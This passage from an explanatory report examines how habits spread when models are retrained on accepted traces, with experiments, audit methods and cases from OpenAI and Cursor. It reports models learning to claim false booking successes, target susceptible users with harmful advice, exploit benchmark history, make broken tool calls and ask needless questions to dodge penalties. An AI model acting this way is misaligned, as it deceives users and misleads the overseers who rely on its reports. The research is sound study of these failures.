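| Blocks | 52 | 110 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 206 |
| Boxes | 33 | 58 | 97 |

Most of the gain came in the first three generations. Later generations also found longer plans. On the blocks tasks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The researchers ran ten generations and saw no sign of collapse.

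Selection accounts for most of the improvement. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on all the block traces, right or wrong, the fifth generation solved 79 tasks instead of 154, even with 4,017 traces instead of 356. The rise from 52 to 79 can't come from selection, because R is 1 when the judge accepts everything. The researchers think it happened because the model got used to the puzzle notation and learned to follow instructions more reliably.

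They tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training traces, so memorised solutions could have inflated the scores. But the model can't have memorised them very well, because earlier generations had solved 356 different tasks (they kept one trace for each) and the fifth generation solved only 154.

They describe a method in which each generation's training starts from the previous generation's model. In the experiments, however, they trained every generation from the original model on the pooled traces, so gains passed from one generation to the next only through the data.

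The loop amounts to reinforcement learning with acceptance as the reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that when users decide which traces to accept, nobody has written the reward down, and it could work against the model's safety training. Any bias in the judge could also accumulate over generations. The paper's experiments don't test either risk, since VAL's standard is explicit and correct.

### One shopping assistant, five judges

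Kongsilp compared a perfect judge with several imperfect ones. In 115 of the 127 runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. It handled 30 requests a day and trained each night on the traces the judge accepted. Each attempt ended with a purchase or after 15 steps, and was scored from 0 to 100 on how well the purchase matched the request. The untrained model averaged 13 on 50 held-out requests.

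| Judge | Mean on day 14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 63 | reached 62 by day 7 and stayed there |
| User's stated verdict | 42 | three runs reached 54–61, two stayed at 14–19 |
| Model's own reflection | 27 | reached 55 by day 7, then fell |
| Own reflection plus the user's words | 23 | reached 45 by day 7, then fell |
| No training | 14 | stayed level |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from one habit, finishing the purchase. The untrained model bought something on 19% of the test requests, and its purchases averaged 67 points. After training with the true score as judge, it bought something on 99%, and its purchases averaged 63 points. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average points gives 13 before training and 62 after, which accounts for the whole rise.

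A trace without a purchase scores zero, so the true-score judge never accepts one. Every accepted trace therefore shows the habit of buying, and training pushes the purchase rate towards 100%. The same judge also rejected traces with badly matched products, yet the model didn't get better at choosing products, so selection can favour a skill that the model doesn't learn from a few hundred traces.

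In the self-judging runs, 17–47% of the accepted traces were failures. This was far below the untrained model's failure rate, so imitating the accepted traces helped at first. A judge with fixed error rates and a positive J shouldn't cause the later decline, but here the judge was the model in training, so its error rates could change from night to night. The decline could also come from retries and preference pairs, which these runs used and the true-score runs did not. Kongsilp ran no version that separates their effect from that of self-judging.

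The decline persisted in five runs that lasted a year and combined self-judging with the user's words. Their scores were back at about their starting level by day 14 and ended at 5 on average, with three runs at 0. A single year-long run with the true score ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, and scores declined with all four.

### How polite thanks became training data

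Kongsilp's alternative to self-judging was the separate frozen model that sees the user's reaction but not the attempt. Kongsilp built three versions of this reader and tested each in five runs:

| Reader | How it decides | Simulated user | Mean on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | one score, learned from satisfaction labels on real chats | states the outcome plainly | 40 |
| v2 | one score, learned from a larger model's labels | reacts more as people do | 23 |
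| v3 | scores a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result | reacts more as people do | 45 |

v1 accepted at most seven traces per run in two weeks, which was enough for four of the five runs to reach 34–59. A few correct examples can evidently teach a model to press the buy button.

For v2, Kongsilp made the simulated user more realistic. When the assistant bought nothing, the user gave up about half the time, often politely. One shopper asked for loafers, got nothing, and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" v2 gave this reaction the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, and the failed attempt went into the training set.

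Three of the five v2 runs trained on one to three such give-ups on the first night. By the next day they scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

One night could do so much damage because a reader accepted at most six traces on a first night, so a single failure might make up most of the training set. Kongsilp also counted each step of a trace as a separate example. A failed attempt usually ran to the 15-step limit, while a purchase took three or four steps, so one failure counted as much as about four successes. Once a model has stopped buying, it has no successes to learn from, but users can still thank it politely after each new failure. In a variant, each attempt counted once and training required five accepted traces, but two of five runs still collapsed.

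v3 was much better at recognising politeness. On recorded reactions, it took 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for v2. This test flatters v3 somewhat, because its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's farewell.

Even a 1% error rate is risky when most attempts fail. On the first day, about 24 of the 30 attempts would end without a purchase, and about 12 of those would end in a give-up. At v2's error rate, the first night would produce about two bad traces per run, compared with about one for every eight runs at v3's rate. One of the five v3 runs trained on a give-up on the first night, fell to 0 and stayed there for all 60 days.

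The other four v3 runs were at 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the true-score runs. They fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their accepted traces were failures. Training data was scarce because v3 accepted traces only after a clear verdict, which yielded about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true score.

Scarcity may not fully explain the loss, since the v1 runs had even fewer traces and kept their gains for two weeks, though nobody followed them for longer. In Price's equation, the selection term still favoured buying, so the loss must have come from transmission, perhaps from training on the same few dozen traces night after night. As a direct test, Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-score judge to two traces a day.

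Across 97 of the two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their accepted traces tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the true-score runs). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has stopped buying can only produce failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader as judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the exception never accepted a trace.

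### When the customer can't see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right, but in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the result is a database change that the customer never sees. Kongsilp ran Qwen3 agents with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days on airline and retail tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer and v3 interpreting how each conversation ended. When one customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent didn't complete the task, yet the customer said "That is all I needed." v3 correctly detected that the customer was satisfied, but the customer wrongly believed the task was done.

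Before training, Kongsilp compared v3's verdicts with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. The paper doesn't report Youden's index (J), so the J values and predictions below are calculated from its numbers. The last column is for the larger agent.

| | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J | Predicted success after one exact round | Measured success, day 0 to day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
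| Airline | 6% | 30% | −0.24 | 25% → 6% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 0.44 | 11% → 51% | 11% → 3% |

Failures should spread when J is below 0, and they did on airline tasks. Runs that used the true outcome as the judge trained on the same tasks and all ended at 35%, so the judge used in the other runs probably caused the fall.

Retail success was predicted to rise, but it fell by about three of the 40 test tasks. Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise, so the drop may not be real, but there was no sign of the predicted rise. One possible reason is that retail and airline tasks trained the same adapter, so the agent may have carried bad habits from airline conversations into retail ones. If a third of the practice conversations were about flights, the acceptance rates imply that flights made up about half of the accepted traces, and that 94% of those were failures.

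Some other figures don't fit the theory well. Over the whole experiment, v3 accepted 10–20% of successful conversations and, by the same kind of arithmetic, about 8% of failed ones. The overall J is therefore slightly positive, which should mean slow improvement, but the larger agent's success on all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. The smaller agent had nearly as many accepted traces per day, and 80% of them were also failures, but its airline success stayed at 35%.

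The airline estimate is also fragile. The published percentages suggest that it rests on about 16 successful conversations, of which v3 accepted one. Each condition had only three runs, and there were no runs without training.

Even when the true outcome determined which traces were accepted, the larger agent's success on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%, and its overall success fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the accepted traces came from airline tasks, where these small models succeed more often. Some airline requests should be refused, whereas succeeding at a retail task takes 4 to 16 correct tool calls. The accepted traces may therefore have contained too many refusals, which would be another case of the task mix making a habit more common. This is a guess, because Kongsilp doesn't report how often the agents refused.

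### What models learn from simulated approval

Two years earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already seen hidden results mislead users' feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs.

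In one setting, the model had to book flights, hotels or tickets with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a low rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement.

Such behaviour took hold within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it. This speed is consistent with the theory. A judge that accepts one conversation in 16 can make a rare habit up to 16 times as common in one round of imitation, so a habit found in one conversation per thousand could become dominant in three rounds. Williams and colleagues got similar but slower and less reliable results when they trained the model only to imitate the top conversations.

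The habit can also grow in conversations with a small group of users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. R was far above 1 for those users, but this would have been hard to see in an average over all users. The model could also learn to identify susceptible users by an arbitrary cue, their favourite colour.

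Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in general safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful habits, even when it made up 75% of the training set. This fits the earlier point that outside data must cover the requests where the habit occurs. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

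One possible remedy for hidden results is to ask for feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping adviser on ratings from a language model playing the customer. When the ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The adviser had learned, for example, to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and real value rose.

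Visible outcomes don't help if the audience prefers a misleading message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. They then fine-tuned each model on whichever of two messages most simulated readers preferred. Harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation became more common in nine of ten comparisons, though often only slightly. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. Choosing between two posts can at most double the rate, but chance could explain the small excess. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

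### From simulated to real users

All of these loops depended on simulated users, who may be too easy to please. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative and gave more positive feedback. Real customers might therefore have thanked Kongsilp's agents less often after they failed. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports a similar problem in sales conversations. When an agent pushed to close a sale, simulated customers resisted half as often as real ones, so a training loop that used them would over-reward pushing.

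Real users' reactions can amplify habits too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a model that predicts which messages users will give a heart. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live test, hearts rose by 28% with the strongest training, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. With R at 2, two exact rounds of imitation would also give 2.8%, but this may be a coincidence because Han and colleagues used a different training method.

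There is also evidence that real users' reactions can improve a model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations without accepting or rejecting any of them. Their method checks how seeing the user's next message changes the probability of each token in the answer, then strengthens the tokens that become more likely. Most benchmark scores rose or stayed level. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. But the conversations came from older OpenAI models and each model trained on them only once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions to its own answers.

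## Audits that estimate the conditions before retraining

Before retraining a model, a company can estimate whether a habit will grow. R depends only on the current model's traces and the judge's verdicts. A running product's logs already contain both, unless someone has deleted the rejected traces.

### Why the rejected traces matter

R can't be estimated from accepted traces alone. Suppose error-hiding handlers appear in 11.8% of accepted traces. R is then 1.2 if they appear in 10% of all traces, 1 if they appear in 11.8%, and 0.76 if they appear in 15%. The audit therefore needs a random sample of all the model's traces, drawn before any selection.

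That sample should include traces that nobody judged. When traces are selected by user reactions, a trace that gets no reaction stays out of the training set, so it counts as not accepted. Omitting such traces from the sample would hide any effect of the habit on whether users react at all.

Developers reject many fixes for reasons unrelated to quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers rejected 46% of the fixes proposed by four coding agents. In a sample of 306 unmerged fixes, the reasons included low priority and lost sessions as well as incorrect code. Rejections unrelated to quality don't distort R if they affect both kinds of trace at the same rate. For example, if developers turn down a fifth of otherwise acceptable work for unrelated reasons, acceptance rates of 60% and 50% fall to 48% and 40%, and R is still 1.2.

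### How many traces an audit needs

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of traces with the habit and 50% of those without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, an audit needs about

7.85 × [ a₁(1 − a₁) + a₀(1 − a₀) × p/(1 − p) ] / (a₁ − a₀)²

traces with the habit, where a₁ and a₀ are the two acceptance rates and p is the base rate. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for that significance level and power.) At a base rate of 10%, this comes to 210 traces with the habit, or about 2,100 random traces. At 2% it comes to about 190, but finding that many takes some 9,600 random traces.

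If the logs already contain the verdicts, auditing 9,600 traces takes little more work than auditing 2,100. If each verdict costs money, it is cheaper to search for the habit first and then judge about 385 traces with it and about 385 without it.

### Comparing answers to the same request

Calculating R within each type of task removes only part of the effect of the task mix, while comparing answers to the same request removes all of it. OpenAI has used this kind of comparison to trace a habit in its own models.

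With an automatic judge, developers can generate several new answers to each logged request and compare those that show the habit with those that don't. Multiple answers to the same request are less useful for estimating the judge's overall error rate, because its errors cluster by request. With the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured, eight answers to one request provide about as much information about that rate as 1.7 answers to different requests.

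Developers can also edit an answer and judge both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used GPT-4o to add one suspected trait to each answer, keeping the substance and changing as little as possible. The edits were meant to train reward models to ignore such traits, but the same kind of edit can measure a judge's preference for them. For the coding assistant, a script could remove each handler and rerun the tests. If 12% of the traces pass only with their handler and 2% pass only without it, about 110 pairs are enough to detect the ten-point difference.

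The edit measures only how the judge responds to the handler. A model that hadn't written the handler might have fixed the underlying error instead, and only newly generated answers can show whether it would have.

### Relabelling with a trusted check

To find out whether the judge's errors favour the habit, developers need to relabel a random subset of traces with a better check, then calculate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately for traces with and without the habit.

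Another language model is often not good enough for this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study that tested five model judges, each with five prompting strategies, on identifying false successes on τ²-bench. None scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A panel of judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

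For code, the project developers' tests are a better choice, as long as they run the code being judged. In Dipongkor and colleagues' data, existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 65% of merged Python changes, so passing those tests was no evidence that the new code worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) grades coding agents with developers' hidden tests, and found that agents asked to review code barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. It uses a test environment only if 20 human-written patches pass at every stage. This guards against tests that reject correct code, but tests that accept incorrect code can still get through.

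### A worked audit of the coding assistant

Suppose the coding assistant's team draws 4,000 random traces and a scanner finds handlers in 400 of them. The judge had accepted 240 of those 400 and 1,800 of the other 3,600. The team then relabels 100 traces from each of the four groups:

| | Traces | Good, of 100 relabelled | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler, accepted | 240 | 60 | 144 | 96 |
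| Handler, rejected | 160 | 10 | 16 | 144 |
| No handler, accepted | 1,800 | 90 | 1,620 | 180 |
| No handler, rejected | 1,800 | 10 | 180 | 1,620 |

The TPR is 144/160 = 90% with a handler and 1,620/1,800 = 90% without one. The FPR is 96/240 = 40% with a handler and 180/1,800 = 10% without one. The team has to scale the relabelled counts up to the full groups before calculating these rates. Using the relabelled samples of 100 directly would give an FPR with a handler of 40/130, or 31%.

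Of the traces with handlers, 40% are good, compared with 50% of those without. The tipping point is therefore again 13.3 points of extra leniency towards bad traces with handlers. The measured leniency is 30 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 39, so the judge's errors probably explain why it favours handlers. The harm from handlers is less certain, because the ten-point gap in quality has an interval of about 2 to 18.

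R is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.31. The forecasts below assume that R stays constant, that training copies its data exactly and that human code contains handlers at a rate of 2%. The threshold is the share of human data above which a habit that people never show would die out.

| | Low R | Estimate | High R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| Threshold for human data | 9% | 17% | 24% |
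| Handlers after five rounds, no human data | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| Handlers after five rounds, 20% human data | 7% | 9% | 13% |

Without human data, the habit grows at every value in the interval. With 20% human data, the interval includes both growth and decline from the current 10%. A cautious team would plan for the high end. Holding handlers at 10% there takes a human share of about 25%, compared with 18% at the central estimate. Estimating the threshold to within two points either way would take about 52,000 traces, which is feasible if the logs include the verdicts and a program can detect the habit.

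The scanner's errors also affect the estimate of R. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the traces without handlers, the estimate would fall to 1.14. If it instead missed half of the real handlers, the estimate would hardly change, at 1.19. For a rare habit, avoiding false alarms is therefore more important than finding every case.

The relabelled traces also help update the forecast. If the share of good work rises by ten percentage points in both groups while the judge's error rates stay the same, R falls to 1.12.

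### Finding habits that nobody has named

An audit like this needs a list of habits to check, which a language model can help draw up. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a model describes each trace in its own words without knowing whether the agent succeeded. A model then looks for recurring patterns, and the researchers calculate how often each appears in passed and failed traces. Agents abandoned the graphical interface for the command line or other tools in 38% of failed traces and 19% of passed ones. If half of all traces had passed, R for that habit would be about 0.59. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) applies a similar approach to bug-fixing agents. Successful agents tended to run code that supported their proposed fix before they changed anything.

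Such searches test many patterns at once. At the 5% significance level, about five of every 100 patterns that don't affect acceptance will appear to affect it by chance, so the team should recalculate R on new traces for any interesting pattern.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for differences between groups of traces without asking a model what is wrong. Their tool summarises each action, places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group is more common than the others. A person then reads examples from those areas. This method exposed agents that had copied solutions from a project's version history in the Commit0 coding benchmark. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, one model's score dropped from 50% to 19%.

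In another test, the tool rediscovered a similar exploit that made up only 2% of one model's actions. Claude Opus 4.6 had judged an example of this exploit to be routine until it received a report of the problem. Across three tests, reviewers needed to read 6 to 23 times as many actions with random sampling as with the tool.

The method works only if the groups differ. For a training loop, the natural groups are accepted and rejected traces, and a habit equally common in both has an R of 1 anyway. A rare habit with a high R is more worrying, because there may be too few examples for it to stand out on the map.

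### When the judge's errors change

An audit measures the judge on the current model's work, but the judge may do worse on the next model's. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged each other's answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its FPR therefore rose from 32% to 83%, so its J on the stronger model's answers was at most 0.17.

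Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones build a consistent argument on an early mistake. They compared different models, so the result doesn't show how fast a judge deteriorates as one model trains, but it is still a good reason to repeat the relabelling every round. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that continually sends about 10% of the traces a rule rejects to a second checker. This catches good traces rejected by mistake, but a team worried about a harmful habit also needs to recheck accepted traces.

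Error rates also differ between contexts. Kongsilp retrained the second version of the user-reaction reader nine times, leaving out a different type of task each time. On the missing type, the reader mistook between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions for approval. People's preferences vary too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly people's choices between two answers favour a trait, with zero meaning no preference. In one dataset politeness scored 0.14, and in another it scored 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero.

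### A small trial retraining

Logs can't show what the model will learn from the accepted traces, and reading the traces may not reveal it either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Machine learning researchers who read the data identified the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model identified it in 86%. Ye and colleagues also cite a real case in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

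Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects without training. They averaged a model's internal activations over the dataset and added the result to its activations while it answered test questions. Training on one dataset raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader from 9% to 98%, but the method predicted only 22%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the rate fell to 3% after training. Training this model took 28 to 42 minutes on a single GPU, so a trial run may be practical as well as more reliable.

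A useful trial trains two copies of the current model, one on accepted traces and the other on an equally large random sample of all traces. The second copy's data isn't selected, so any change in its habits comes from training and generation. The difference between the copies shows the effect of selection. Both copies should answer the same requests with the product's system prompt and temperature. Distinguishing a habit rate of 10% from one of 11.8% takes about 4,900 answers from each copy.

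The trial models can also reveal habits that were missing from the list. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the same prompts and found an undocumented rise in answers containing tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. But their methods missed the habit of a model trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption never showed in its answers to those prompts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares models' internal features, which might help in such cases, but it presents the method as a first step that needs validation.

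*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more targeted tests. Each one starts from a moment in a real session just before an agent misbehaved, for example by claiming that tests had passed without running them. Another model then writes the next turn. The results can be used to compare the current model with the trial copies, but they don't give a habit's base rate, because every test starts from a situation in which some model went wrong.

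Finally, the team can run an automatic judge and the trusted check on the first copy's answers. This gives an estimate of R for the next round before any user has seen the new model.

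## Deployed systems in which a habit spread through training

Companies seldom publish acceptance ratios for their products, but a few have explained how a habit spread through training. Four of these accounts are detailed enough to compare with the theory. In all four, a reward in reinforcement learning amplified the habit. Only OpenAI's account of its models' habit of mentioning goblins also describes reusing model outputs as fine-tuning data.

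### Goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was increasingly mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first measured the habit in November, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention a few creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

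Mentions of creatures rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy", which OpenAI's system prompt described as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". These shares imply that the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the others.

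That figure shows where the habit was common, but not whether training favoured it, so it isn't an acceptance ratio. It also makes the 175% rise harder to interpret, because a change in traffic could have produced a rise of that size. At these rates, if Nerdy responses went from none to 2.5% of the total, mentions would increase by a factor of about 2.9 (0.975 + 0.025 × 78), even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI doesn't report how popular the personality was before and after the GPT-5.1 launch.

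The training runs provide better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this, and chance probably can't either. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with creature outputs scoring higher in 16. If either kind of output were equally likely to score higher and the datasets were independent, creature outputs would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time.

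It is less clear that the reward favoured the word itself, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a habit can spread through such a correlation. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test after training. The covariance term of Price's equation closely predicted the change.

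The right fix depends on why the model's mentions of goblins spread. If they spread only because they accompanied a playful style, another reward for playfulness could bring them back. OpenAI could check this by removing the creature from each answer and scoring the answer again.

OpenAI acknowledges that a single goblin could be charming, and people tired of the habit only when they met it repeatedly. But a reward that scores one answer at a time can't account for earlier answers the user has read. Users' fatigue therefore couldn't directly lower the acceptance ratio as the habit spread.

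### How the goblins reached everyone else

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. For example, if the rate under the prompt doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%, a rate of 0.1% without it would rise to about 0.2%. In terms of Price's equation, the habit was selected under the Nerdy prompt and spread to other prompts through transmission.

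Such transfer isn't automatic. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small models on answers that all mentioned goblins, then tested them under many system prompts. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts used in training:

| Training | Under the training persona | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
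| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First without, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona prompt barely affected other contexts on its own, but it raised the goblin rate there by another 22 points when it followed goblin training without a system prompt. The gap between the training prompt and other prompts was 62 points when Zhao and colleagues trained only with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The experiment doesn't reproduce the incident, because it used imitation where OpenAI used a reward. But it suggests that reusing goblin-filled outputs in general training data could make the effects of later persona training spread more widely.

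OpenAI reports that the reward made creature words more common in the answers the model generated during training, and that some model-generated answers then became supervised fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't report that these examples came from users' conversations, so this loop resembles training on deployment traces but may not be an example of it.

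In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. If Nerdy's users switched to the other personalities, that alone would have cut mentions by about two thirds, based on the earlier figures. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison, so Nerdy traffic can't explain the rise. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed along with the recycled examples. OpenAI has not published a training run that removes one of these and keeps the other.

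The evidence matches the conditions for amplification, but the numbers needed to calculate the habit's growth are missing:

| Condition | What OpenAI found | What it didn't publish |
|---|---|---|
| Over-representation | Creature outputs scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | The size of the advantage, or acceptance rates with and without creatures |
| Correlated reward | A reward for a playful style favoured creature words | Whether the word or the surrounding style earned the higher score |
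| Reproduction | Many creature examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Their share of the data, or the share of fresh human data |
| Transfer | Similar relative rises with and without the Nerdy prompt | The absolute rates in either case |

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words. The investigation had also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone had to check the words before filtering them.

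These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on a personal blog the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction suppresses the habit in the model's answers but leaves the weights unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to stop the habit spreading during training. They trained one model on goblin answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and mixed in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while those under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 62.7%. This approach confines a habit to the one personality where a company wants it, but doesn't remove it from that personality.

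### Broken tool calls and missing edits at Cursor

Cursor's training of Composer, its coding model, is closer to a true deployment loop. Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026 that in each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. The rewards adjust the model directly, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe reusing accepted traces as examples to imitate.

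Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the method increased the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Through the loop, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was making broken tool calls, as described earlier, which went unpenalised because Cursor discarded invalid examples. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

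The second was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. For example, if a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher.

With these numbers, the incentive would reverse on any request where the edit would probably succeed, and questions would level off at some intermediate rate. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in Cursor's reward meant that the incentive never reversed, so there was no such rate and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of edits. Jackson and colleagues don't give the old or the new formula.

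A habit of asking questions can also spread beyond the training tasks where it was useful. Reflection, an AI company, reports a case in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In some training tasks, simulated users left out information that the model had to ask for, and the model then began asking needless questions in other conversations. Reflection added two graders. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised answers that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection weighted each penalty by how precisely the grader matched human labels, and the unnecessary questions became less common.

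### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users, who are trying to get work done, will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a "bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

Cursor found and fixed both habits, which gives the argument some support. But both were obvious in the logs, and Cursor discovered the drop in edits through its monitoring. The reward was already based on real users' behaviour, yet it had encouraged the questions. The argument assumes that the reward reflects what users want, and that assumption is in doubt when a model finds a loophole.

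User feedback is an even weaker check on habits that users can't see. Composer normally receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an error-hiding handler may cause trouble weeks later. Suppose 10% of edits contain a fault. Without a handler, half of these faults cause a crash within the hour and the user rejects the edit, so users accept 95% of edits. With a handler, users notice only a tenth of the faults within the hour, so they accept 99%.

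The acceptance ratio is then 1.04. Under the odds rule, the habit would grow from 10% to 50% in about 53 rounds, or 11 days at Cursor's fastest pace. Real updates may move the model less than an exact round of imitation would, so this could take longer. Measuring whether edits persist wouldn't reveal the problem, because code that fails silently is likely to stay in place.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback should help with faults that appear before the user responds, but it won't help with later ones, such as a price lookup that first returns zero a month later.

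### Approval of a sycophantic model

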